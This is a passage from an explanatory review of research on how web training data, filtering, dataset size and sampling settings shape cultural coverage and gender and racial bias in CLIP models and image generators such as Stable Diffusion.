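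| Pairs used for training | Number of pairs | ImageNet | GeoDE, worst region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best pairs with English captions only | 16.0 million | 28.3% | 66.6% |
| Best pairs with original captions | 25.6 million | 31.6% | 68.8% |
| The same images, captions translated | 25.6 million | 30.4% | 66.8% |
| Best pairs chosen after translation | 25.6 million | 32.9% | 70.9% |
| Best original pairs plus best translated pairs | 51.2 million | 33.6% | 72.5% |

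The third row shows that translation itself made results somewhat worse. Web captions are often strings of keywords, which translation software handles badly. The improvement came from the second round of filtering, which let in different images. Only about two thirds of the images in the second row also appear in the fourth. In a separate comparison that kept the top 30% of pairs, filtering after translation raised GeoDE accuracy in every region, and most in Africa, by 5.5 points.

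The images usually discarded include pictures of things that English captions rarely mention, such as the *kiji*, Japan's national bird, or the *yalı*, a Turkish waterside house. They also show different versions of common objects, such as stoves. Nguyen and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from the picture alone whether its caption was in English. It was right 67% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

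Translated data raised the ImageNet score here but lowered it in Pouget and colleagues' main experiment. One likely reason is that Nguyen and colleagues had far fewer English pairs. Their English-only model trained on each of its 16 million pairs about eight times, so good foreign pairs were more useful than further repeats. Quality filtering probably matters too. In a smaller experiment, Pouget and colleagues removed about 60% of their data with a filter trained on global data, and the drop in ImageNet score shrank from 2.1 points to 0.6.

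Adding captions in other languages doesn't supply information that people everywhere leave out. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) tested a model from Nguyen and colleagues on kinds of reasoning that captions rarely spell out, such as negation and the order of events. The model did worse than one trained on LAION's English captions. The LAION collection is also much larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language, but it provides no evidence that non-English captions fill this gap.

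### MetaCLIP: choosing by concept

Filtering after translation still relies on a model to pick out good pairs. In *Demystifying CLIP Data*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2023) instead select pairs by the words in their captions. With their method, MetaCLIP, they tried to reconstruct how OpenAI selected CLIP's training data, using a list of about 500,000 concepts similar to OpenAI's.

The software first discards every caption that contains no entry from the list, which removes about half of the English ones. It then limits how many pairs each entry can bring in. If $n_e$ captions contain entry $e$ and the cap is $t$, the entry selects each of them with a probability of $t/n_e$, or 1 if $n_e$ is below the cap. A pair stays if at least one of its entries selects it:

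$$P(\text{kept})=1-\prod_{e}\left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{t}{n_e}\right)\right)$$

With OpenAI's cap of 20,000, the entry "photo", which occurs in 54 million captions, selects only one in 2,700 of them. The repair shop's caption "Second-hand Raleigh, one careful owner" has a better chance of being kept. If "Raleigh" is on the list and occurs in 15,000 captions, the software keeps all of them, whatever similarity score CLIP would give them. More than 20,000 captions with "photo" can also be kept, because many contain a rarer word as well.

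Without the cap, a few common entries would dominate, since the 16,000 of 500,000 entries that exceeded it accounted for 94.5% of all matches. Xu and colleagues report that models trained on 400 million pairs reached an ImageNet accuracy of 60.8% with matching alone and 65.5% with the cap, compared with 60.0% for LAION-400M and 63.4% for OpenAI's own data.

MetaCLIP avoids the biases of filtering with CLIP, but its concept list still comes mostly from the English Wikipedia. Its cap on captions per concept also balances only how often words appear. The cap can reduce the number of captions with the word "engineer", but it doesn't make the engineers in the remaining pictures more varied.

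*MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to more than 300 languages. Each language has its own concept list, since the same letters can mean different things. For example, "mit" is German for "with" and also the name of a university. Each language also has its own cap, set so that rare concepts supply 6% of the matches, as they do in English. Applying the English cap everywhere would let common words dominate the smaller languages. In a test with a small model, separate caps raised ImageNet accuracy from 61.1% to 64.7%.

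The main results come from ViT-H/14, which is larger than any CLIP model OpenAI released. The Dollar Street scores aren't comparable with those of Pouget and colleagues, who trained a different model.

| Data | Pairs seen in training | ImageNet | Landmarks | Dollar Street | GeoDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13 billion | 80.4% | 52.8% | 37.2% | 93.4% |
| Worldwide | 13 billion | 79.5% | 65.8% | 37.2% | 94.3% |
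| Worldwide | 29 billion | 81.3% | 69.0% | 37.9% | 93.4% |

Chuang and colleagues say that worldwide data can improve English performance, and the last row supports this, but the model in that row trained on 2.3 times as many pairs. With equal training, worldwide data lowered the ImageNet score, and the smaller ViT-L/14 lost accuracy even with the extra training. A developer with a fixed training budget therefore still faces the trade-off. Google's SigLIP 2, also from 2025, was trained on data that is 90% English.

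The landmark score rose by 13 points with equal training, while the score for household objects didn't change. Pouget and colleagues found the same pattern before they translated the captions. Local captions name local buildings, which a model can't learn about anywhere else, but they may contain little information about the objects in a poor family's kitchen.

The number of languages or countries in a dataset is therefore a poor guide to how much of a culture it covers. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) used captions to match images in several large datasets to countries, and found that a country's share of the images is only moderately correlated with how varied they are. *The Culture Funnel* (2026), which studied data for language models, found that adding languages widens the range of places covered but raises the share of cultural content by less and less.

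### Training on 100 billion pairs

In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) tested whether quality filters do harm even when every caption is English. They took three English sets of 5 billion pairs each from a new version of WebLI with 100 billion pairs. They chose one set at random, one with CLIP, and one with a classifier they had trained on web data. The table gives error rates, so lower is better.

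| Test | Random English pairs | CLIP filter | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of Western tests | 23.2% | 22.1% | 23.4% |
| Average of six cultural tests | 49.5% | 55.0% | 61.8% |
| Household objects (Dollar Street) | 49.4% | 51.4% | 47.1% |
| Landmarks | 44.2% | 46.4% | 70.2% |
| Guessing the country (GeoDE) | 68.9% | 78.2% | 86.8% |

CLIP filtering improved the Western average by about one point and worsened the cultural average by more than five. Most of that loss comes from the three cultural tests that require guessing where a picture was taken. On the three that test recognition, the error rate rose by only one to two points. The filter therefore removed a lot of information about places, but its effect on recognition was smaller than the average loss. The classifier did much worse on landmarks, so replacing CLIP with another filter isn't necessarily an improvement.

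The researchers also compared models trained on 10 billion and 100 billion unfiltered pairs, using the same amount of training. Scores on Western-oriented tests hardly changed. With the larger dataset, a medium-sized model's accuracy at guessing which country a Dollar Street picture came from rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. Languages that are rare in the data benefited more than common ones, probably because even a language with 0.04% of the pairs, roughly Telugu's share, has about 40 million examples in the larger dataset.

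Wang and colleagues say that the larger dataset also reduced the differences in accuracy between groups. That is true for world regions in GeoDE, where the gap between the best and worst region shrank at every model size. It's doubtful for income, because the gap on Dollar Street fell by about one point in two models and rose by 0.6 points in the third. In Pouget and colleagues' experiment, replacing English-only data with translated global data narrowed the income gap by five points, a larger change than Wang and colleagues got by increasing the data tenfold.

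Raising the share of rare languages helped somewhat. Seven of these languages, including Swahili and Bengali, together made up 0.8% of the data, and the researchers raised each to 1%. For the medium-sized model trained on the largest dataset, the error rate for guessing which country a GeoDE picture came from fell from 57.9% to 53.3%, while the ImageNet error rate rose by only 0.3 points.

### Recognising cultures and avoiding stereotypes

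Pouget and colleagues distinguish between recognising things from many cultures and avoiding stereotypes about people, and they didn't test the second. A model could name every landmark in Lagos and still associate nurses with women. More pictures from a region could even make stereotypes worse if many come from news about war and crime, as some of LAION-400M's pictures of Middle Eastern people may.

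Wang and colleagues found that filtering image-text pairs with CLIP reduced gender bias by one measure but made the model worse on all six cultural tests. To measure gender bias, they had each model label random ImageNet pictures "male" or "female". The model trained on random English pairs chose "male" for 81% of the pictures, compared with 64% for the model trained on CLIP-filtered pairs.

The result for gender is surprising, because Hong and colleagues found that CLIP filtering removes women's faces at a higher rate than men's. But many ImageNet pictures show animals or objects, so the test may partly measure how the model treats the words "male" and "female" when nobody is in the picture.

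## How much of a model's bias can be traced to its data?

Wang and colleagues' result for gender suggests that counting the people in a dataset is not enough to predict what a model will do. Researchers also need to know how patterns in the data come to affect the model.

If an image generator almost never draws a woman when asked for a welder, its training data may include too few welders for the model to learn much about them, or plenty of welders who are nearly all men. The link can also be indirect. If captions with "welder" often mention a workshop, and pictures of workshops mostly show men, the model can connect welders with men even if the pictures of welders are balanced. The model may also exaggerate a mild skew in the data, either during training or while generating an image. Better data could fix the shortage and both kinds of link, but developers may have to change the model or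 its settings to stop the exaggeration.

### Rare concepts and rare combinations

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied how a concept's scarcity in training data affects models' performance on it. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 standard tests, from species of fish to actions such as brushing teeth. For each concept, they counted the image-text pairs in five datasets, including LAION-400M, in which the caption contained the concept's name and tagging software found the concept in the image. They then compared these counts with the scores of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators.

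Accuracy rose with the logarithm of the count:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx a+b\,\log_{10} n$$

Here $n$ is the number of matching pairs and $b$ is the gain from each tenfold increase. If $b$ is 10 points, going from 1,000 pairs to 10,000 adds 10 points, and gaining another 10 requires a total of 100,000 pairs. Over two thirds of the concepts hardly occurred in the datasets. On 290 of the rarest, such as eggnog and the wormsnake, CLIP models were up to 20 points less accurate than on ImageNet.

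The trend remained when the researchers removed the 50 million training pairs most similar to the test images, so near-copies of the test images don't explain it. It also appeared in models trained on 30 million synthetic pairs with a different mix of concepts, which makes it less likely that the trend arises simply because rare concepts are harder to recognise. The lines in the published graphs average the results for concepts with similar counts, so they look smoother than the results for single concepts would.

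A shortage of examples could explain why models do badly on objects from places that rarely appear in the data, but it doesn't explain stereotypes well. *BiasIG* (2026), a test of eight image generators, points out that if Black people were merely scarce in the data, generators would leave them out to a similar degree in every context. Instead, the skew in the generated images followed stereotypes.

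How often concepts appear together in the training data also matters. In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, Qu and Xie (2025) calculated the pointwise mutual information of word pairs in LAION-400M's captions, a measure of how often two words appear together, corrected for how common each word is. They generated images of 200,000 of these pairs, each combining an ImageNet object with something else, and tested whether a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M recognised the object. Accuracy was 14 percentage points lower for the 5% of pairs with the lowest values than for the 5% with the highest. For example, the model recognised a broom less reliably when it was beside something that rarely shares a caption with brooms.

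The generator might have drawn unusual combinations badly, so Qu and Xie also pasted small pictures of other objects onto real ImageNet photographs. Pasting in an object that rarely occurs with the photograph's subject lowered accuracy by up to 10 points. The effect also appeared in LLaVA, a model that uses a CLIP encoder to answer questions about images. LLaVA tended to answer "yes" to questions about things that often occur together, whatever the picture showed.

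CLIP can still handle new combinations. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, found that its performance on pairs of objects that never appeared together in its training data could be predicted from how often each object appeared there. The two results are compatible if CLIP can combine familiar objects but does better with familiar pairings. Both results concern objects, not people. If they also hold for people, a model could be worse at recognising a female firefighter than a male one even after training on many images of women and many of firefighters.

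### Predicting gender bias from the captions

Girrbach and colleagues used their gender labels for LAION-400M to test the link between people and words directly. They started with 3,488 social categories, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", and added 405 words from *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024), an audit of CLIP. They kept only words that were in a standard dictionary database and occurred at least 100 times in the dataset, which left 2,261 social categories and 356 of the audit's words.

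For each word, they collected the captions that contained it and kept those whose images showed only women or only men. Their measure of bias in the data was the share of these images that showed women. Suppose 1,000 captions contain "beekeeper", and 400 of the images show only men, 100 show only women, and the rest show hives, bees or mixed groups. The share of women is 100 out of 500, or 20%.

To measure bias in CLIP, the researchers compared the word's vector with the vectors of many images of women and men:

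$$d(c)=\frac{\bar s_F(c)-\bar s_M(c)}{\sigma(c)}$$

Here $\bar s_F(c)$ is the average similarity between the category $c$ and the images of women, $\bar s_M(c)$ is the average for the images of men, and $\sigma(c)$ is the standard deviation of the similarities over all the images. A positive result means CLIP places the category closer to the images of women. Dividing by the standard deviation puts all categories on the same scale. If "beekeeper" has an average similarity of 0.200 with the images of women and 0.210 with those of men, and the standard deviation is 0.020, then $d$ is −0.5.

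Each word now has a share of women $p$ in the data and a score $d$ in the model, and the researchers fitted a straight line through all these points. Suppose the line is $\hat d=2p-1$. For beekeepers it predicts −0.6, so it misses the real score by 0.1. The statistic $R^2$ adds up such errors over all categories:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_c(d_c-\hat d_c)^2}{\sum_c(d_c-\bar d)^2}$$

The denominator is the error from guessing the average score $\bar d$ for every word. $R^2$ is 1 if every point lies on the line and 0 if the line predicts the scores no better than the average.

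For Stable Diffusion, the researchers used prompts such as "A picture of a beekeeper". They generated images until they had 100 that each showed exactly one person with a recognisable gender, or until they had made 500 attempts. The model's score was the share of these images that showed women.

For the 2,261 social categories, $R^2$ was 0.71 in CLIP with test images from LAION-400M, and 0.57 and 0.64 with images from two other collections. $R^2$ was 0.64 for Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4. The linear fit was weaker for the words from the CLIP audit, probably because many of them are adjectives that often describe things other than people.

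### What "60–70%" means

Girrbach and colleagues say in summary that a linear fit predicts 60–70% of the gender bias in the models. This figure is an $R^2$, so it can't show that the data cause about two thirds of the bias and the model causes the rest. The table gives invented results for three models trained on the same data.

| Share of women | Job A | Job B | Job C |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the training images | 30% | 50% | 70% |
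| Model that copies the data | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Model that draws more men in every job | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Model that exaggerates each skew | 10% | 50% | 90% |

All three models have an $R^2$ of 1, because a straight line predicts each one's results perfectly from the data. The statistic measures how well the data predict which jobs lean more towards women than others. It doesn't detect a shift towards men across all jobs, or a uniform exaggeration of the differences between jobs.

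Girrbach and colleagues found signs that models shift toward men relative to their training data. Stable Diffusion produced mostly men for many categories in which the data showed mostly women, and CLIP tended to place words closer to men when the data were roughly balanced between men and women.

Measurement errors can raise or lower $R^2$. A word with 100 captions may have only 25 usable images, and a share of 50% based on 25 images has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Random errors of this size lower $R^2$. The researchers attribute the unexplained variation to amplification and more complicated effects of the data, but some of it is probably noise.

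Errors that affect both measurements in the same way make the fit look better. One of the three models that labelled training examples for the dataset's gender classifier also labelled gender in Stable Diffusion's images. If that model and the classifier both tend to mistake women in overalls for men, the data and the generated images will seem more alike than they are. This is plausible because the classifier sometimes guessed gender from clothing when most of the person was hidden.

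The datasets don't match exactly either. Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B, not on LAION-400M, and its text encoder comes from OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data are private. LAION-400M is a reasonable substitute, since Dominguez-Catena and colleagues found a similar male majority in LAION-5B. Udandarao and colleagues also found strong correlations, from 0.63 to 0.97, between concept frequencies in four web datasets. But if the datasets are this similar, LAION-400M would partly predict the bias of a model trained on any of them. The fit is therefore better evidence that the bias comes from web data in general than from LAION's selection.

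The line also fits less well within a narrow group of words. Almost all of the 59 crime words that the researchers tested leaned towards men in both the data and CLIP, but the size of the skew in the data only weakly predicted its size in the model. The researchers attribute this to the small number of words, though there was also less variation to predict. For race, the results were inconclusive because too few captions connected the categories with people who weren't White, so there is no equivalent of the 60–70% figure for the link between Middle Eastern people and crime, one of the strongest associations in the dataset.

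### The amplification paradox

A curve fitted the Stable Diffusion results slightly better than a straight line, and its shape suggested that skews in the data became more extreme in the images. Most earlier audits couldn't detect this because they compared generated images with employment statistics. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) still makes that comparison. It reports that 76.4% of 8,000 images from four generations of Stable Diffusion showed men, and that the models underrepresented women compared with the US workforce. That gap could come from the data, the model or both.

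Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared Stable Diffusion's images with its training data instead. For each of 62 occupations, they sampled 500 training images whose captions named the job. They then generated 500 images with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". If $T$ is the percentage of women in the training images and $G$ the percentage in the generated ones, then

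$$\text{amplification}=|G-50|-|T-50|$$

Women appeared in 25% of the training images of engineers and 10% of the generated ones, so the generated images were 15 percentage points further from an even gender split. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, this difference averaged 12.57 points across all occupations and prompts, so the model seemed to make stereotypes much worse.

Most of this difference came from comparing prompts that never mentioned gender with training captions, 59.5% of which did. Captions often mentioned gender because it was unexpected for the job. They stated the gender of 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. If the data included 20 female and 80 male mechanics, leaving out the captions that mention gender would remove about 14 women and 24 men, reducing women's share from 20% to about 10%. Among engineers whose captions didn't mention gender, 10% were women, the same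 share as in the model's images.

The same word can also mean different things in a short prompt and in a caption. "President" in a caption may refer to the head of a company or a sports association, but when given a short prompt, Stable Diffusion usually drew a national leader. The researchers therefore also selected the 500 captions per job most similar to each prompt and, in a further test, used the training captions as prompts.

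| Comparison (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| Any caption that names the job | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Most similar captions, without gender words | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as prompts | 0.68 |
| Training captions without gender words used as prompts | 2.05 |

The 0.68 figure understates how much the model amplifies bias, because many of those prompts stated a gender, and the model generated the stated gender 98.4% of the time. The 2.05 figure is a fairer estimate of amplification when the prompt doesn't state a gender. The result also depends on the prompt's wording. With both corrections, amplification was 1.11 points for prompts beginning "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 points for those beginning "A portrait photo of".

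The averages can also hide a general shift towards men. If women's share falls from 30% to 20% in one job and from 70% to 60% in another, the formula gives +10 and −10, which average to zero even though women's share fell in both. Seshadri and colleagues also excluded occupations in which the majority gender changed. Their low averages are therefore compatible with Girrbach and colleagues' finding that some categories with mostly women in the data produced mostly men.

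The correction traces more of the model's bias to its data, because the skew already existed in the captions that most resemble the user's prompt. It does not help a user who types "engineer" and gets men in nine of ten images.

### What training and settings add

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, avoided the problem of captions by training generators that take no prompts. They used about 200,000 celebrity portraits labelled for 40 attributes, along with a collection of fashion photographs. Most of their generators were diffusion models, like Stable Diffusion. They generated 10,000 images at a time and used the same classifier to label the real and generated images.

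The frequency of clear-cut attributes changed by an average of 0.71 points in the portraits and 0.98 points in the fashion photographs. For attributes that come in degrees, the changes were 3.25 and 4.73 points. Many images lie close to the classifier's cut-off for these attributes, so slight changes in appearance move many of them across it. The averages count changes in both directions, so they don't show that the models exaggerated majorities.

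The design of the model may matter too. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) describes generators trained on handwritten sixes and nines in fixed proportions. A simple model roughly reproduced the proportions, while models with more levels of processing exaggerated them. The majority also grew when the researchers used portraits, 58.3% of which showed women. Zhang and colleagues instead made the layers of their diffusion models wider, and their large model changed the frequencies less than their small one. Adding depth may therefore affect bias differently from adding width.

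The same trained model can even reduce or amplify bias depending on its settings, as Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, showed. A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture step by step. At each step, the software usually calculates one direction of change with the prompt and one without it, then exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde s=s_{\text{prompt}}+w\,(s_{\text{prompt}}-s_{\text{no prompt}})$$

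A higher guidance scale $w$ makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. It can also exaggerate whatever the model associates with the prompt. As a rough approximation, guidance changes the odds of drawing a man like this:

$$\text{odds}_{\text{guided}}\approx\text{odds}_{\text{prompt}}\times\left(\frac{\text{odds}_{\text{prompt}}}{\text{odds}_{\text{no prompt}}}\right)^{w}$$

If a model without guidance would draw men in 70% of pictures for "lawyer" and in 55% of pictures with no prompt, guidance with $w=2$ would raise the share of men for "lawyer" to about 89%.

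Roos and colleagues trained models on images with a known skew. The generated images were less skewed than the data at low guidance and more skewed at high guidance. The number of sampling steps had a similar effect. When the researchers asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "A portrait photo of a lawyer", increasing the number of steps raised the share of men from 94.9% to 98.7%, and the share kept rising after image quality had levelled off.

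These settings could explain part of the exaggeration in Girrbach and colleagues' Stable Diffusion results. A single amplification figure depends on the prompts and settings used as well as on the model.

### Changing the data and training again

Comparing existing models gives only indirect evidence of causes. Ghate and colleagues used a regression to separate the effects of training data, architecture, number of parameters and dataset size on the associations in their 131 CLIP models. The choice of dataset was the only significant predictor. But the datasets differ in their sources, filters and captions, so the regression can't identify which difference matters. For example, models trained on CC12M had some of the weakest associations. People's names in that dataset's captions had been replaced with the word "person", and Ghate and colleagues suspect that this helped. Testing this would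 require restoring the names and retraining the same model.

OpenAI trained one copy of GLIDE on unfiltered data and another on filtered data, so the filter is the likely reason women almost disappeared from the second copy's pictures of CEOs. Pouget and colleagues compared models trained on three versions of WebLI. Their evidence about recognising landmarks is stronger because they trained each model several times.

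Changing a model's training data doesn't always change its bias. *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* (2024) gradually replaced the real images in two captioned datasets with versions generated by Stable Diffusion. Models trained on the altered datasets didn't become consistently more biased.

A correction can also work on one test and fail on another. When Qu and Xie trained CLIP further on photographs with objects pasted into them, the accuracy gap between common and unusual pairings fell from 10 points to 1 on new photographs edited the same way. But on the fully generated images, the link between how common a pairing was and the model's accuracy hardly changed.

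Nobody has yet run the equivalent test on the line that Girrbach and colleagues fitted. The test would require changing the share of women in some occupations in LAION-400M, leaving other occupations alone, and training CLIP from scratch on both the original and the altered dataset. If the line describes a causal effect, raising women's share of beekeepers from 20% to 50% in the invented example should raise CLIP's score by 0.6. If the score rose by much less, other captions or the training process would have to account for the rest.

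## Does a larger dataset make a model more biased?

Developers have often treated size as a substitute for careful selection. Google researchers who collected 1.7 billion image-text pairs for a model called ALIGN argued that a large enough dataset makes "heavy work on data curation and annotation" unnecessary. Birhane and colleagues call this belief "scale beats noise", the idea that wrong captions do little harm if correct ones far outnumber them.

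That works for random mistakes, but not for a skew that runs through the whole web. Suppose 90% of the web's pictures of engineers show men. In a random sample of $n$ pictures, the share of men will be within this distance of 90% about 95 times out of 100:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{n}}$$

With 100 pictures the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, and with a million it is 0.06. The larger sample only reproduces the skew more exactly, so size alone should neither create nor remove such a bias. But developers rarely enlarge a dataset by random sampling. They usually loosen a filter or add new sources, and the extra pairs may differ from the earlier ones.

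### Hateful captions in LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en

For their 2023 audit, Birhane and colleagues compared 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M with 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en, taking 100,000 from each of the files that make up the datasets. Their hate-speech detector gave each caption three probabilities, for hateful, targeted and aggressive language. The hate content rate is the percentage of captions for which at least one of these exceeds a threshold, usually 0.5:

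$$\text{HCR}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\max(p_i^{\text{hateful}},\,p_i^{\text{targeted}},\,p_i^{\text{aggressive}})>0.5\bigr]$$

The rate was 0.298% in LAION-400M and 0.344% in LAION-2B-en, an increase of about 5 captions in every 10,000.

The audit's best-known figure is an increase of "nearly 12%". The researchers calculated it from the top of the smaller dataset's confidence interval (0.292 to 0.304) to the bottom of the larger dataset's (0.341 to 0.347). The increase between the two central estimates is about 15%, so the published figure is a cautious estimate of the relative change, but readers can easily take it to mean that 12% of the captions are hateful.

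The difference between the two average rates is unlikely to be due to chance, because it is far larger than the variation among single files would produce. Rates for single files ranged from 0.26% to 0.33% in LAION-400M and from 0.297% to 0.382% in LAION-2B-en. At these rates, LAION-400M contains about 1.2 million flagged captions and LAION-2B-en about 8 million. The total matters to someone cleaning the data, but the rate, which changed only slightly, matters more for a model that trains on a fixed number of pairs.

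It is less clear that size caused the change. LAION lowered the similarity threshold from 0.3 to 0.28 for the larger dataset, and Birhane and colleagues suspect that it also drew more heavily on poor-quality parts of Common Crawl. The effect of the lower threshold is hard to guess. Insults probably score low because they don't describe anything visible, but captions from pornographic sites can describe their pictures closely and score high. LAION's table lists every pair's similarity score, so researchers could recalculate the rate for the pairs in LAION-2B-en that score at least 0.3. If the rate fell to 0.298%, the lower threshold would be enough to explain the change.

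With only two datasets, any difference between them will look like an effect of size. Convincing evidence of a trend would require several datasets built the same way. The researchers recommend repeating the test with other hate-speech detectors.

### Portraits labelled "criminal"

A small change in captions may not noticeably affect a model. In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) looked for an effect in 14 CLIP models trained on the same two datasets. They used 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database, in which everyone wears the same grey T-shirt and has a neutral expression.

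Each model assigned each portrait the closest of eight labels: "human being", "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". The researchers took the last seven from OpenAI's test of the original CLIP and added "human being". The table gives the share of portraits labelled "criminal", first for the models trained on LAION-400M and then for those trained on LAION-2B-en. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 have about 150 million parameters each, and ViT-L/14 has 428 million.

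| Portraits of | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 99% → 80% | 89% → 49% | 12% → 77% |
| Latino men | 98% → 51% | 84% → 38% | 2% → 71% |
| White men | 89% → 33% | 63% → 27% | 8% → 61% |
| Asian men | 89% → 10% | 42% → 10% | 0% → 29% |
| Black women | 81% → 8% | 44% → 33% | 21% → 41% |
| Latina women | 16% → 1% | 21% → 14% | 4% → 39% |
| White women | 9% → 1% | 13% → 21% | 2% → 23% |
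| Asian women | 11% → 0% | 7% → 2% | 0% → 7% |

According to the paper's abstract, the probability in the large model rose by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men. These figures are percentage points, so the relative increases are much greater, about sixfold for Black men. In the two smaller models, the rates fell for all groups of men.

The racial gap can grow even when the rate falls for both groups. In ViT-B/32, the larger dataset reduced the rate for Black men by 20 percentage points and for White men by 56, so the gap between them grew from 10 points to 46. The gap also grew in ViT-L/14, from 4 points to 16, but shrank in ViT-B/16, from 26 to 23. Whether the gap grows can also depend on how it is measured. In ViT-L/14, it grew in percentage points, but the ratio of the rate for Black men to the rate for White men fell from 1.5 to 1.3.

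With more data, the large model mainly switched from one insulting label to another for Black and Latino men. For Black men, "criminal" gained 63 points in this breakdown while "suspicious person" lost 65. For Latino men, "criminal" gained 69 and "suspicious person" lost 75. The large model had already given most of these men an insulting label when trained on less data. The switch matters because "criminal" is the worse accusation, but "human being" also became slightly more common for both groups. The "human being" label fell most for White women, by 56 points, and for Latina women, by 41.

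### How much weight can the portrait test bear?

The model has to pick one of the options, and "human being" is the only harmless one. Few people would write "a photo of a human being" under a portrait, so CLIP may have learned only a weak link between that caption and portraits. Plain, unsmiling portraits may also resemble police photographs. Either problem could raise the rates for everyone, but neither explains why they were higher for Black men than for White men.

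Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that a different choice of labels could easily reverse the results. They respond that they made the most ordinary choice at every step, copying OpenAI's labels and the standard example code, and still found serious bias. This is a good argument against using such models to judge people, but a weaker one about dataset size, because with the same choices, bias rose with the larger dataset in one architecture and fell in two.

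The evidence is also narrower than the number of models makes it look, because only three architectures were available for both datasets and several of the 14 models are snapshots from the same training run, one pass through the data apart. Training length also differed. According to the released models' names, ViT-L/14 trained on about 13 billion pairs from LAION-400M, counting repeats, and on 32 billion from LAION-2B-en.

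*On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), an early version of both audits, reported that the association with "criminal" doubled for Black women and quintupled for Black men as the dataset grew. In the 2024 results, only the largest model shows such increases, though people still repeat the 2023 figures as a general effect of scale.

In *Data Matters Most*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) repeated the comparison with different photographs and labels, and added OpenAI's original models. They used about 11,000 portraits from FairFace, the collection used to train the program of the same name, and PATA, a set of 4,934 pictures of people in settings such as offices and laboratories. They measured max skew, the largest relative gap between two groups. If a model gives a crime label to 12% of one group and 8% of another, the skew is (12 − 8) ÷ 8 = 0.5. For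 race, they averaged the skew over all pairs of groups.

| Crime labels | OpenAI's data (400M) | LAION-400M | LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, FairFace, ViT-B/32 | 1.19 | 0.45 | 1.07 |
| Gender, FairFace, ViT-L/14 | 0.23 | 2.18 | 2.65 |
| Gender, PATA, ViT-B/32 | 1.09 | 1.86 | 1.98 |
| Gender, PATA, ViT-L/14 | 0.20 | 3.10 | 1.24 |
| Race, FairFace, ViT-B/32 | 1.81 | 1.64 | 1.30 |
| Race, FairFace, ViT-L/14 | 5.28 | 2.76 | 4.02 |
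| Race, PATA, ViT-B/32 | 3.59 | 0.69 | 1.34 |
| Race, PATA, ViT-L/14 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 4.64 |

Al Sahili and colleagues found that the skew in crime labels rose in six of eight comparisons when LAION's dataset grew. In their tests of labels for warmth and for competence and assertiveness, the skew rose in eight comparisons and fell in eight. These figures don't support their statement that every measure of bias got worse. Girrbach and colleagues repeat the claim that gender skew doubled, but for crime labels it doubled in only one of four cases.

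Relative gaps are also unstable when a label is rare. A model that labels 1% of one group and 2% of another has the same relative gap as one that labels 20% and 40%, although it affects far fewer people. Crime labels were rare here, with ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B giving them to 3% of the FairFace portraits. In the 2024 audit, the same design trained on the same data labelled about 45% of all the portraits "criminal". Changing the photographs and the list of labels therefore mattered more than changing the size of the dataset.

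### More pairs from the same pool

Wang and colleagues ran the cleanest test of size. They compared datasets of 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion image-text pairs, and drew the two smaller ones at random from the largest, so all three had the same composition. Every model trained on 100 billion pairs, counting repeats. The table shows how often each model matched a random ImageNet picture to the label "male" rather than "female".

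| Model | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 83.2% | 84.5% | 85.2% |
| ViT-L | 88.2% | 86.4% | 85.5% |
| ViT-H | 86.8% | 85.0% | 86.6% |

A dataset a hundred times as large made almost no difference. The researchers also tested which of two jobs, such as "secretary" or "manager" and "nurse" or "doctor", models matched to FairFace portraits. Going from 10 billion to 100 billion image-text pairs didn't weaken the link between gender and occupation. The sampling calculation predicts this result for a skew that is common across the web.

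A model may need a larger dataset to learn rare or subtle associations, because a small one can contain too few examples. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) tested whether 43 CLIP models reproduce the impressions people form of faces. People often agree on who looks trustworthy, although trustworthiness isn't visible in a face. The models reproduced human impressions of such invisible traits, including sexuality, only if they had been trained on the largest dataset in the study. They also reflected a bias more strongly when it was more widely shared in a society.

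Averaging could explain this result. With more data, random differences between captions cancel out and a faint but shared prejudice remains. But the finding depends on one dataset, which may differ from the others in more than size.

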